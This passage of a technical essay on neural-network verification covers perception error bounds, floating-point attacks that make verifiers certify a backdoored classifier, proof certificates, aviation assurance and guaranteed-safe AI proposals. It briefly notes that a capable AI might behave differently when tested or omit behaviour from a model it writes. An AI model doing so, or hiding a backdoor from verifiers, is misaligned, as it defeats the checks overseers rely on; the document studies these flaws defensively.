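Most of the unsafe cells would be unsafe with any controller. At full braking, the modelled car decelerates at 7.93 metres per second squared, so in about 32 per cent of the state space it is already too fast and too close to stop in time.

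The colour version replaces the generator with a world model, a network trained to reproduce what a sensor would record. Its latent variables are physical quantities, such as the lighting, so the proof covers a stated range of conditions. An ordinary generator's latent variables have no direct physical meaning. The world model has 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the earlier colour generator, and matches unseen frames more closely. Akinwande and colleagues had so far analysed only three of the undecided cells, and they estimate that the full analysis would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

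These frames also come from a simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the world model to the camera it replaces. They also had to replace the original colour benchmark's distance estimator, an attention network with 1.73 million parameters, so the results in the table are for a convolutional network with 98,000. In a trial of about 10 GPU-hours per network, their method proved 120 cells safe with the smaller network and 10 with the larger. As with certified training, the network that was easier to verify was less accurate, with an average distance error of 0.38 metres compared with 0.17 for the larger one.

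Other recent work has similar limits. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) is restricted to greyscale images of fairly low resolution and a small number of latent variables. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) reduces the error by splitting the set of starting states where doing so best separates the controller's actions. But its deterministic model gives only one image per state, so a proof that uses the model does not cover changes in lighting.

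### Computing the image from geometry

Engineers can also calculate the image from a model of the camera and the scene. In the simplest camera model, a point that is x metres to the side and d metres ahead appears at a distance of

focal length × x/d

from the middle of the image. If the engineer knows where every visible point is, this formula determines how the image changes as the camera moves.

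The MetaRoom benchmark uses this approach for classifiers of indoor objects. Its designers scanned rooms as dense point clouds, projected these into images of 32 by 56 pixels for a range of camera positions, and recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The verifier must show that the classification stays the same for every image within these limits. Some queries cover camera movements of only 0.00001 metres or 0.00025 degrees either way. At that size, covering one centimetre would take 500 queries, and covering a degree of rotation as well would take a million.

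The movements are so small partly because each pixel has its own separate limits. Suppose the edge of a white line sweeps across a row of 20 dark pixels. The pixels turn white one after another, which gives 21 patterns (ignoring shades of grey). But if each pixel can independently be dark or white, there are more than a million patterns, nearly all of which the camera could never produce. A verifier that works with the camera's position instead of the pixel limits can avoid this, but it has to bound the projection formula as well. MetaRoom is also an open-loop benchmark, so even a proof for a large movement would not show that a robot avoids a collision.

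Katz and colleagues object that complicated real-world scenes often have no exact geometric relationship between state and image. A runway is a favourable case because engineers can survey its markings and calibrate the camera. The assumptions are then explicit, which makes them easier to check than those hidden in a trained generator. But the geometric formula does not account for a puddle or a dirty lens unless somebody adds it.

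### Assuming a limit on the perception error

A different approach removes images from the proof. The engineer assumes that the estimated state differs from the true one by at most a fixed amount, and proves that the rest of the system is safe for every such error. For example, if the taxiing network always estimates the aircraft's position as 2 metres too far to the right, the steering law makes the aircraft settle 2 metres left of the centre line, well inside the edge. An error that changes over time could be more dangerous, so the proof has to cover every sequence of errors within the limit.

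Lin and colleagues assume that the error takes the worst permitted value at every moment. They compute a value function that gives the smallest margin to the hazard set that such errors can cause. The system is safe from every state where this margin is positive. If the controller is simple, as in the taxiing system, they can find the worst error exactly, and an unsafe result comes with a sequence of errors that causes the failure. For a neural controller, they use a network verifier to bound the commands over all permitted estimates, then assume that any command within these bounds is possible. This is sound but may cause false alarms. They applied the method to the taxiing controller and to a rover.

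The difficult question about images is now whether the network's errors stay within the assumed limit. Lin and colleagues point out that engineers can always choose a limit large enough to contain every error that occurs in service, though this makes the analysis more conservative. But the required limit may be so large that no controller can be proved safe under it. If glare makes the network's position estimate wrong by 15 metres on a runway 20 metres wide, for example, the estimate is of little use for steering. The approach works best when large errors are rare and the system can detect them.

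A verifier can provide evidence for the limit by bounding the error over all images that a generator or geometric model can produce. The result depends on how well that model matches the real camera. Average errors, such as the braking network's 0.17 metres, are not enough because they do not limit the worst case.

Another source is statistics. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how far a small shift of a fixed camera can change a robot arm's actions in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*. For each of n runs, they drew a random camera position and recorded the largest change in the arm's actions. They then used conformal prediction to find a limit that a new run will stay within with probability 1 − α. The limit is the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the recorded changes are sorted from smallest to largest.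 With 99 runs and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest value. The same calculation works for errors in an estimated position.

Like any statistical guarantee, this one does not cover conditions outside the sampled distribution, such as a camera knocked out of place. Small failure probabilities also require a lot of data. The formula requires at least 999,999 recorded runs for a failure probability of one in a million per run.

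A second sensor can check whether the camera's error stays within the limit while the system runs. Suppose the proof allows a position error of 2 metres, and a satellite receiver is accurate to within 0.5 metres. If an alarm sounds whenever the two positions differ by more than 1.5 metres, the camera's error cannot exceed 2 metres without triggering it. This depends on the receiver's accuracy, which buildings or interference can reduce. A simpler check uses the plant's equations. At 5 metres per second, the aircraft cannot move sideways by more than 0.25 metres in 0.05 seconds, so a 2-metre jump in the estimate over that time must be an error. This check would miss a slow drift.

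After an alarm, the aircraft must be able to stay safe without the camera, for example by braking to a stop. The engineer must prove that this works from every state in which the alarm could sound, including when the aircraft is near the edge of the runway and pointing outwards.

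## Whether a solver's verdict can be trusted: rounding errors, bugs and checkable proofs

A sound method never "proves" a false property, but a program that implements it can. The method treats the network as a formula over the real numbers, while the installed network rounds the result of nearly every operation. Most solvers also round, and any solver may have bugs.

Anyone can test a "violated" verdict by running the network on the counterexample, but a "proved" verdict usually comes with nothing to run, so a false one can go unnoticed.

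### A sum that depends on its order

Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of digits. On a computer that kept only three, 1,000 − 1,000 + 1 would give 1, but 1,000 + 1 − 1,000 would give 0, because 1,001 rounds to 1,000. Double precision, the format MILP solvers use, keeps about 16 digits, so the same error happens with much larger numbers.

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) uses rounding errors to attack MIPVerify, the MILP verifier by Tjeng and colleagues. One neuron in the paper's network can receive the sum ω − ω + 1, where ω is at least 2^54, or about 18 quadrillion. The installed network adds the 1 last, so the neuron outputs 1 and the classification changes. If the solver adds the 1 before the two large terms cancel, rounding removes it, and the solver gets 0 and misses the change. With all three MILP solvers tested and all 8,500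 combinations of weights, MIPVerify wrongly reported that no input changes the classification.

A weight of 18 quadrillion is easy to spot, so they also spread it over extra layers. With 50 layers, weights averaging about 2.1 multiply to the same number. This version still fooled MIPVerify with all three solvers in more than 90 per cent of cases at the smallest ω, and in every case at larger values.

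They then used the neuron as a hidden switch in the digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs that Tjeng and colleagues had verified. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the altered network adds one to its answer, so a 3 becomes a 4. That pixel is black in every image of the dataset, and the property allows each pixel to change by 0.1. A permitted change can therefore trigger the switch in every image, so the true error rate is 100 per cent. MIPVerify reported 4.38 per cent, the same as for the original network.

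Zombori and colleagues suggest adding a tiny random change to every weight before verification. A relative change of up to one part in a billion does not affect the classifier's accuracy, but it can shift a weight of 10^17 by as much as 100 million, so the two large weights no longer cancel. In about half of the altered networks, the switch stays off permanently. In the other half, it works but no longer depends on rounding, so the solver can detect it. In one network of the second kind, MIPVerify exposed the switch for 98.3 per cent of the test images. Either outcome would be acceptable if an authority approved the altered network instead of the original. The defence was designed for only one numerical attack, though, and Zombori and colleagues expect others to be possible.

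### False proofs about ordinary networks

An attacker does not need to design the network. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained two ordinary image classifiers, one for digits and one for colour photographs, and attacked MIPVerify's proofs about them in three steps:

1. Take an image for which MIPVerify has proved robustness, and darken it until the verdict is about to change.
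2. Use the solver to find the permitted change that brings the network closest to a wrong answer.
3. Add random changes of at most 0.0000002 to the pixels, staying within the permitted region, until rounding tips the network into the wrong answer.

They tried 32 images from each dataset on five standard programs for computing the network's convolutions. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified image that MIPVerify had "proved" could not exist. Their attacks succeeded in 8 of 64 cases on one program for graphics processors and in 32 of 64 on another, which uses a faster method with larger rounding errors. The other cases don't show that the network was safe, since some attacks failed only because the solver ran out of time.

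Both attacks are deliberate searches for the worst case, and the second works only where the property holds by a tiny margin. In the small two-neuron network, y never exceeds 2, so rounding errors of about one part in ten million cannot bring it to a hazard at 2.5, though they could matter if the hazard were y > 2. But errors also occur without an attacker. Jia and Rinard cite earlier reports that Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally gave incorrect results on large benchmarks.

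Relaxations can provide some protection against rounding errors because their bounds are looser. CROWN, which computes linear bounds, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones. However, Jia and Rinard also built a network in which the maximum input to one neuron was exactly zero, so the neuron would never become active in real arithmetic. CROWN proved this, but on all five programs they found permitted inputs for which rounding made the neuron active and changed the classification.

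### Repairs for rounding errors

An obvious repair is to prove robustness for pixel changes of 0.1 and claim it only for changes of 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing, because the solver's own error may be larger than the allowance. They discuss three other approaches:

- **Exact fractions.** The solver stops rounding. Every calculation that prepares the query must be exact too, including the neuron limits, and this is likely to be slow. The proof also applies only to a network that computes exactly, which the usual software does not do.
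- **Outward rounding.** The verifier rounds every upper bound up and every lower bound down, so the true value always stays between them. It must also allow for the installed network's rounding errors, which depend on the program and the processor.
- **Coarser numbers.** The network uses only weights and values that are multiples of fixed steps. If every exact result is a multiple of 0.001 and the computer's error is below 0.0005, rounding to the nearest 0.001 restores the exact result. The solver and the network then agree, but training such networks to be robust is a less developed field.

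Jia and Rinard favour outward rounding over exact fractions for practical use, and ask developers to state which implementations their proofs cover. That request can be hard to meet on parallel hardware, which may add the same numbers in a different order on each run. Zombori and colleagues point out that the proof must then hold for every possible order.

Some tools guard against rounding errors. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 verification competition, report that it maintains "floating-point soundness". The description of α,β-CROWN in that competition's report lists 32-bit and 64-bit floating point as options but does not mention soundness.

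### Counterexamples that work on only one machine

The competition's organisers check each counterexample by running the network on the reported input in a standard program. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated the property on one machine but not on another. Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that the organisers would therefore publish two sets of results. One set accepts a counterexample only if the output violates the property exactly. The other also accepts counterexamples whose outputs miss the threshold by up to 0.000001.

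The choice between the exact rule and the tolerance can determine whether a correct proof is scored as an "incorrect result". Suppose the hazard in the small network is y ≥ 2.0000005. One tool correctly proves that the network cannot reach it. Another reports a violation at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, where y = 2. Under the exact rule, the organisers reject this counterexample and the proof stands. With the tolerance, they accept it and penalise the first tool for a wrong answer.

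The table shows how often this affected four tools in the main track. (SobolBox, which samples instead of proving, had far more errors under both rules.)

| Tool | Incorrect, exact rule | Incorrect, with tolerance | Fall in credited proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In every row, errors rise by as much as credited proofs fall, so the extra errors appear to be "proved" verdicts that the organisers overruled because of a near miss. Some of these verdicts may be wrong, while others may be correct for properties that hold by less than 0.000001.

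The exact counts of 5 and 2 are not necessarily counts of false proofs, because the organisers' category, "incorrect results (or missing CE)", also includes "violated" verdicts without a valid counterexample. The published tables do not separate the two. α,β-CROWN and nnenum do not appear in either list.

For a safety engineer, a property that holds on one processor but fails on another has too little margin anyway. With a slightly larger hazard set, the system would fail the check on both.

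### Benchmarks with known answers

The competition can expose a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample. Otherwise, a false "proved" earns the same points as a true one. In many benchmarks, the tools are more likely to all miss a counterexample because the designers remove the cases in which a simple attack succeeds. The vision-transformer benchmark's designers acknowledge that it may not reveal soundness problems for this reason.

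*SAT ReLU*, a benchmark built from logical formulas with known answers, avoids this problem. Only half of the formulas have a solution, so the benchmark can reveal both false proofs and false violations. But its networks have a single hidden layer and do not resemble trained ones.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on networks with hidden counterexamples. Each network is trained to misclassify certain inputs chosen in advance, while staying correct and robust on most others. The benchmark keeps only the counterexamples that standard attacks fail to find, because verifiers usually begin with such an attack, and an easy counterexample would end the run before the part that produces proofs started. Its 206 planted counterexamples exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Two of these tools came first and second in the 2025 competition, so a good ranking doesn't rule out bugs.

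The competition has since adopted a version of the benchmark, and Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 version adds a residual network, in which some connections skip layers. In 2025, every instance had a counterexample, and this was in the published description, so a tool could avoid all errors on the benchmark by never answering "proved". Scoring that year still depended on counterexamples that the tools produced, although Kaulen and colleagues plan to explore using the known answers instead.

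Like any test, these benchmarks can reveal a bug but cannot show that none remains.

The method itself can also be wrong. For the small network, CROWN uses the upper line h ≤ z/2 + 1 for each neuron. If a developer left out the "+ 1", the verifier would compute the bound y ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and wrongly report as proven that y never reaches 1.5, when it actually reaches 2. Developers normally rule out such mistakes by proving on paper that their bounds hold for every possible network. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) aims to automate these proofs, which currently require considerable expertise. Such a proof covers the rules for computing bounds, but the program that applies them may still contain bugs or round incorrectly.

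### What a proof certificate contains

Developers can have a solver output a proof that a much simpler program can check, instead of trying to make the whole solver reliable. For linear constraints, the proof is a list of multipliers, given by Farkas' lemma, that combine the constraints into a contradiction.

The table shows them for the hazard y ≥ 2.5 when both neurons of the small network are active and y = 2·x1. Every constraint is in "less than or equal to" form.

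| Constraint | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| y − 2·x1 ≤ 0 | 1 | y − 2·x1 ≤ 0 |
| −y ≤ −2.5 | 1 | −y ≤ −2.5 |
| x1 ≤ 1 | 2 | 2·x1 ≤ 2 |
| Sum | | 0 ≤ −0.5 |

The sum is impossible, so no input in this case can reach the hazard. The multipliers 1, 1 and 2 are the certificate. Gokavarapu (2025) explains in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* that a checker has to confirm that no multiplier is negative, that the variables cancel, and that the number left on the right is below zero. The check does not depend on how the solver found the multipliers.

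The full proof also needs certificates for the cases where one neuron is inactive, and the checker must confirm that the cases together cover every combination of phases. It must also confirm that neither neuron's output can exceed 2, a limit the solver derived from the limits on x1 and x2. In a larger network, the solver derives many such limits during its search, and each one the proof uses needs its own justification.

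Checking takes much less work than searching. The solver may need millions of steps to find the right cases and multipliers, but the checker only multiplies and adds. It can therefore afford exact fractions when the solver cannot. Small errors in the multipliers need not spoil the proof either. If rounding changed the last multiplier from 2 to 1.9999999, the sum would be

−0.0000001·x1 ≤ −0.5000001.

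This is still impossible, because x1 is at most 1.

An exact checker would have stopped the attack by Zombori and colleagues, because a false claim about the network in real arithmetic has no valid certificate. It would not have stopped Jia and Rinard's attack on CROWN, where the claim was true in real arithmetic but rounding in the deployed network caused the violation.

### Producing certificates and checking them

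Marabou can produce certificates of this kind, as *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes. The resulting proofs can be very large. If a search ends with 1,000 discarded cases and each certificate has 10,000 multipliers, the proof contains 10 million numbers, not counting the justifications for derived limits. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), producing proofs slows a verifier down because storing them takes a lot of memory and because the verifier has to switch off any optimisation that its proof format does not support.

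One remedy is to shorten the proof. A solver derives many facts that the proof does not need. In the small network, for example, it might derive that z1 must be at least 0.5 for y to reach 2.5, which the proof above never uses. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, remove such facts, then look for further dependencies that the proof can do without. Their best algorithm made proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller and cut checking time by 30 to 88 per cent, but verification took 7 to 20 per cent longer.

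Another approach is to prove the property for a simpler network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. The proof must then show both that the property holds for the simpler network and that its outputs include the original's. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production* describes a design that uses CORA to simplify the network and Marabou to produce the proof, but presents it as work in progress.

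The checker can also be wrong. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's built-in checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic. It can catch many of the solver's mistakes, but its own rounding errors could in principle make it accept a false proof. Researchers have therefore written another checker for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a language that lets them prove properties of the program itself. In their work on the clause-learning verifier PICID, Isac and colleagues knew of no other formally verified checker for neural networks. They also note that the Imandra checker does not support some basic optimisations, which restricts it to small networks.

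PICID instead writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT proofs. It combines Marabou's arithmetic with the logical steps of its SAT solver in a single proof, which an existing general-purpose checker can process and a proof assistant can reconstruct. In Vancomycert, Sirman and colleagues had to enter Marabou's verdict into their Rocq proof as an axiom. PICID's approach could eventually help Rocq prove such verdicts as theorems by checking a certificate.

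Certificates are still not standard among the fastest verifiers. None of the seven tool descriptions in the 2025 competition report, including the one for α,β-CROWN, mentions them. Kaulen and colleagues call requiring certificates a longer-term goal. An additional obstacle for MILP verifiers that rely on Gurobi is that much of what a commercial solver does internally is proprietary.

For linear bound propagation, the difficulty seems more practical than mathematical. Its bounds are also weighted sums of inequalities. CROWN's first bound on the small network, y ≤ x1 + 2, is the sum of one upper line for each neuron. But α,β-CROWN processes boxes very quickly, and a checkable proof would require storing and checking the lines and multipliers for every box it discards.

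Until then, engineers can run a second verifier that a different team wrote. This would catch many bugs, since two programs are unlikely to contain the same one. But if both verifiers assume real-number arithmetic, both can produce a proof that does not hold for the installed network.

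## What must be true for a proof about a model to hold of the real system

A correct verdict of "unsatisfiable" establishes only that a formula has no solution. To conclude that a real aircraft will stay on the runway, or that a real car will not hit an obstacle, an engineer needs five premises:

1. The hazard set contains every harmful state.
2. The plant model allows everything that the real plant can do.
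3. The system operates only from the starting states and under the conditions that the query assumes.
4. The installed network gives the same outputs as the verified one.
5. The solver's verdict is correct.

The argument works by contradiction. If harm occurred, the system would have travelled from a permitted starting state into the hazard set while following the verified network's commands. Because the model allows everything that the real plant can do, it would contain the same trajectory, and that trajectory would satisfy the query, which the solver has shown to be unsatisfiable.

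Rounding errors and bugs can make the solver's verdict wrong, and the best defence is a certificate that an independent program checks. No solver can check the other four premises, because they concern the world outside the formula. If each of the five has a 1 per cent chance of being false, the argument has up to a 5 per cent chance of failing. If a premise is false, the proof no longer rules out harm, though harm may not follow.

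### Whether the hazard set covers every harm

In the cruise-control problem, the hazard set consists of the states in which the car is too close to the one in front. A controller could avoid all of them by braking so hard that the car behind runs into it, and the proof that it never reaches the hazard set would still be correct.

The usual defence is to do a hazard analysis before writing any queries. Engineers list the system's functions, ask what happens if each one fails, activates late or activates when it should not, and express every harmful outcome as a condition on the system's state. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that evidence about an AI system needs a clear link to the aviation safety assessment.

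Nobody can prove that such a list is complete. For conventional software, engineers can partly check it by measuring which code runs when they test the requirements. Code that none of these tests reaches may point to a missing requirement or an unintended function. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a presentation from the aerospace company Collins Aerospace, explains that this check doesn't work for neural networks because tests reach full coverage far too easily and no layer, neuron or weight corresponds to a particular requirement.

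Engineers can also enlarge the hazard set to be cautious, but it may then be impossible for any controller to avoid. For example, a car in dense traffic may be unable to keep a large gap both in front and behind.

### Whether the model allows everything the plant can do

The invariant set in the braking example, distance ≥ speed²/10, assumes that the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If a wet road reduces this to 3, the car needs 67 metres instead of 40 to stop from 20 metres per second, and the proof does not cover braking on that road. The verdicts on the pendulum and VerticalCAS also depended on the model's assumptions about when the controller updates and how the pilot responds.

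Engineers usually deal with this by adding a disturbance d to the plant's equation and proving safety for every sequence of values that d can take within a chosen set. Lin and colleagues use such a term for errors in the model as well as for outside forces such as wind. If the car's braking can be anything from 3 to 5, the safe set becomes

distance ≥ speed²/6,

which covers both roads. The price is that on a dry road the car starts to brake about 27 metres earlier than it needs to.

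The limits on d have to come from measurements. Engineers can record how the real plant moves and check whether the model permits each recorded movement. If the model rules out even one of them, it is wrong. Passing this check does not prove the model correct, even with a thousand recorded movements, and the measured limits apply only to the conditions in which they were measured. For example, limits measured on wet roads do not cover ice.

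Wider limits don't help if the model leaves something out. In this model, d represents only variation in braking, so no value of d represents a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. The engineer could add pedestrians who may appear anywhere at any moment, but then only a stationary car could be proved safe. A useful model has to exclude some behaviour, and somebody has to justify each exclusion.

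### Whether operation stays within the assumed conditions

Aviation engineers call the conditions for which they design a learned component its operational design domain. A system can leave this domain without malfunctioning, for example, when a patient's white cell count recovers to a level below the range that the Vancomycert proof covers.

If the network has a few measured inputs, a monitor can compare each one with its limits. This check is exact if the sensors are accurate. For images, the check must be less direct. Cofer lists a method called SCOD ("Sketching Curvature for Out-of-Distribution Detection"). It first works out which small changes to the network's weights would alter its outputs on the training data. In service, it estimates how much the other small changes would alter the output for the current image. A large effect suggests that the training data did not determine what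 the output should be.

But a low score does not prove that an image lies inside the set that the solver examined. A stricter threshold catches more unfamiliar images but also causes more false alarms. At 20 images a second, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand means a false alarm every 50 seconds on average.

Systems often respond to an alarm by switching to a simpler backup controller. Cofer describes collision-avoidance demonstrations in which a neural network and a conventional planner each proposed an avoidance plan, and a separate program predicted the paths of both aircraft and selected a plan. The demonstrations included a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network. Such a backup is worth having even for a network that engineers have analysed. Cofer and two other researchers used Marabou to check a Boeing collision-avoidance network and found that it always turned away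 from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction. But they also found a case in which it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

With a backup controller, the safety argument depends on the predictions, the switch and the backup, rather than on a proof about the network. In the standard theory, which Lin and colleagues describe, a program computes every state from which the worst disturbance can force the system into the hazard set, whatever the controller does. Outside this set, the network can give any command, as long as the backup takes over at the edge. The theory assumes that the controller receives the true state. If a sensor overestimates the distance to an obstacle by 5 metres, the backup takes over 5 metres too late, so one faulty sensor can cause both the network and the backup to fail.

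### Proving the parts separately

A system with many components is usually too large to verify in a single query. Assume-guarantee reasoning gives each component a contract, which states what the component guarantees if certain assumptions hold. The taxiing analysis, for example, assumes a limit on the camera's error, and a contract for the camera would guarantee that limit. If the camera's contract holds only in daylight, the conclusion that the aircraft stays on the runway also holds only in daylight.

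Contracts can also depend on each other. Suppose the camera is accurate only below 10 metres per second, and the controller keeps the speed below 10 only while the camera is accurate. If both conditions hold at the start and each component relies only on what the other did at earlier steps, both guarantees hold at every later step by induction. If each relies on the other at the same step, the argument is circular and may not prove either guarantee.

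Some assumptions remain that no component guarantees, such as daylight, proper maintenance or the behaviour of other traffic. Writing the contracts at least identifies them, so engineers can assign each to a monitor, an operating rule or a person.

### Whether the installed network is the verified one

Between training and installation, engineers may compress a network to 8-bit integers, compile it for another processor and connect it to software that scales its inputs. This last step is easy to overlook. The ACAS Xu networks expect distances in feet. If the software supplied metres, an intruder 1,500 feet away would appear to be 457 feet away. Every property proved about the network would still be true, but the network would be receiving the wrong distances.

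The most direct defence is to verify the exact file that goes into the product, together with the scaling. When this is impossible, engineers can try to bound the difference between the verified and installed versions. In the small two-neuron network, y never exceeds 2 and the hazard starts at 2.5, so any installed version whose output differs by less than 0.5 also stays below the hazard threshold. The bound must hold for every permitted input, and testing can miss the largest difference.

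Cofer's outline of the planned industry standard includes a separate step in which developers must show that the installed version preserves the trained model's properties and must test its robustness on the target hardware. Retraining creates a new network, so the old proof no longer applies unless someone shows that the new network differs little enough from the old one.

### A bearing network as a test case for aviation

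In aviation, DO-333, a supplement to the main software standard, has described since 2011 how formal analysis can replace some tests of conventional software. In April 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace published a report on whether proofs could be used similarly for neural networks. EASA's summary, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, says that formal methods can provide evidence about a network's stability, its robustness and whether it behaves as intended. The report recommends no particular tool, and EASA adds that the tools need further development before they can handle larger networks.

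The test case was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error does not directly affect how an aircraft is flown. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) turned the network's requirements into properties. Stability means that a small change in the input causes only a limited change in the estimate. Monotonicity means, roughly, that signs of greater wear must not increase the estimate.

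These requirements should hold for every possible input, but Kirov and colleagues checked them only around the points of the test dataset. They used a relaxation to try to prove the properties and simulations to look for violations. Kirov and Rollini (2024) also published the network as a benchmark in *Remaining Useful Life Predictor for Aircraft Equipment*, and it became the Collins RUL benchmark in the yearly verification competition.

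Even proofs for every test point would leave most of the input space unexamined. If a network has 400 inputs and each may vary by 5 per cent of its range in either direction, the region around one test point covers 10^−400 of the whole space. This matters less than the figure suggests, because most of that space contains readings that no bearing would produce. But someone must still show that the test points represent the readings that real bearings do produce. Kirov and colleagues left empirical evidence for this step, and bounds on its error, to future work.

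### What credit a proof earns from regulators

Cofer proposes that the evidence should depend on what happens if the network fails and on how complicated the network is. If a failure would have only minor consequences, black-box testing and a description of the network, its data and its operating conditions might be enough. A network whose failure could be catastrophic would need a full development process and a justification that it has no unintended behaviour. A formal proof, mathematical reasoning by hand or extremely dense test data could provide that justification.

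In Cofer's view, this second route can be used only for networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, which excludes those that process images. Verifiers have improved since 2023, but they still cannot define the set of images that a real camera may produce.

SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are still writing the official standard together, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. By October 2026, *WG-114*, the page of EUROCAE's working group, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting reports on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

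EASA published its first proposed rules on AI trustworthiness in November 2025. The comment period closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is to apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also released a new draft of its technical guidance, which for the first time covers advanced automation with little or no human intervention.

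*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA sets objectives for developers, but no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods meet them. A developer has to convince the authority case by case, so it is too early to say how many tests a proof will replace.

A proof can support the claim that a network is robust within its domain. EASA also expects evidence that the training data are representative, that the people involved have realistic roles, and that somebody will detect falling performance or unexpected behaviour in service. Applicants must also state the system's intended and prohibited uses, which the proof takes as given.

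### Could the same argument cover general AI systems?

Some researchers want to extend this kind of argument to AI systems that write software, give advice or do scientific work. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose running powerful AI only if it comes with a proof that it meets requirements set by humans. Their strongest point is that checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so an untrusted AI system could search for the proof and a small, trusted program could check it.

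Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, divide the task into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The world model can include uncertainty, and the verifier may prove a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. The researchers favour proof partly because tests cover only the situations that somebody tries, and a capable system might behave differently when it is being tested.

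Among the five premises, the specification defines the hazard set and the world model replaces the plant model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs about the physical world apply at best to rough approximations of it. He says the most serious threats from AI involve people, biology and large amounts of existing software, for which nobody has adequate models or could collect enough data to set them up. He also argues that a proof about a physical system cannot simply be supplied with the system, as a proof about a program can, because somebody has to keep checking that the system still matches the model.

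This is difficult for an AI assistant that answers questions. If the model allows a reader to do anything after reading an answer, it covers all real readers, but every answer could lead to harm, so only an assistant that never answers is provably safe. A narrower model excludes some reactions, and nobody knows how to show that those reactions never happen. A similar problem arises in biology. Engineers might prove that a DNA-synthesis machine never makes a sequence on a list of known pathogens, but to prove that it never makes anything harmful, they would need a model that predicts what every other sequence does in a living body.

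In a later reply, *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Nora Ammann argues that the approach offers guarantees relative to a model and was never meant to provide certainty about the world. She adds that when the model is explicit, other people can inspect, test and improve it. This is a good answer for systems with a limited task and known physics. The British government's research agency ARIA has backed the idea with a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, intended for uses that include infrastructure such as power grids. The reply is less convincing for an assistant that talks to millions of people, because a model open to inspection can still leave out most of what matters.

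Computation is another obstacle, even where the physics is known. Closed-loop tools are already hard to apply to small controllers such as the one for spacecraft docking, and a model of a city's traffic or a national economy would be far larger.

### What changes when AI writes the proofs

Proofs about software used to take an enormous amount of work. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, reported in 2009 that proving some 8,700 lines of code correct had taken about 20 person-years. AI is quickly reducing the work required. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. On a separate test of Dafny proofs alone, the best success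 rate had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year.

This supports Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that AI can do much of the proving. But the models didn't have to write the specifications, and a bad specification can be worse than none. Suppose an engineer asks for a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and this is easy to prove. The engineer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

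Software is the most favourable case for the proponents because, unlike a bearing or a reader, a programming language has an exact definition. Even so, a model of software can leave something out. Spectre, a group of attacks disclosed in 2018, extracts secrets by measuring how long a processor takes over certain operations. The proofs about the seL4 kernel did not model such timing, so they remained correct but did not rule out the attacks.

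According to EASA's 2026 paper, an AI-based tool may not need formal approval if its outputs are fully and independently verified. A proof that a trusted checker accepts seems to meet this condition, whichever program wrote it. A world model or list of hazards written by AI does not, because no program can check either against everything that might happen. AI can still help with both, for example by suggesting hazards that engineers have missed or by searching flight records for movements that the model rules out. But if the same AI system writes the model and the proof, the model may leave out behaviour that would make the proof fail. People who did not rely on that system would have to examine the model, and for a large model this could take longer than the proof used to take.
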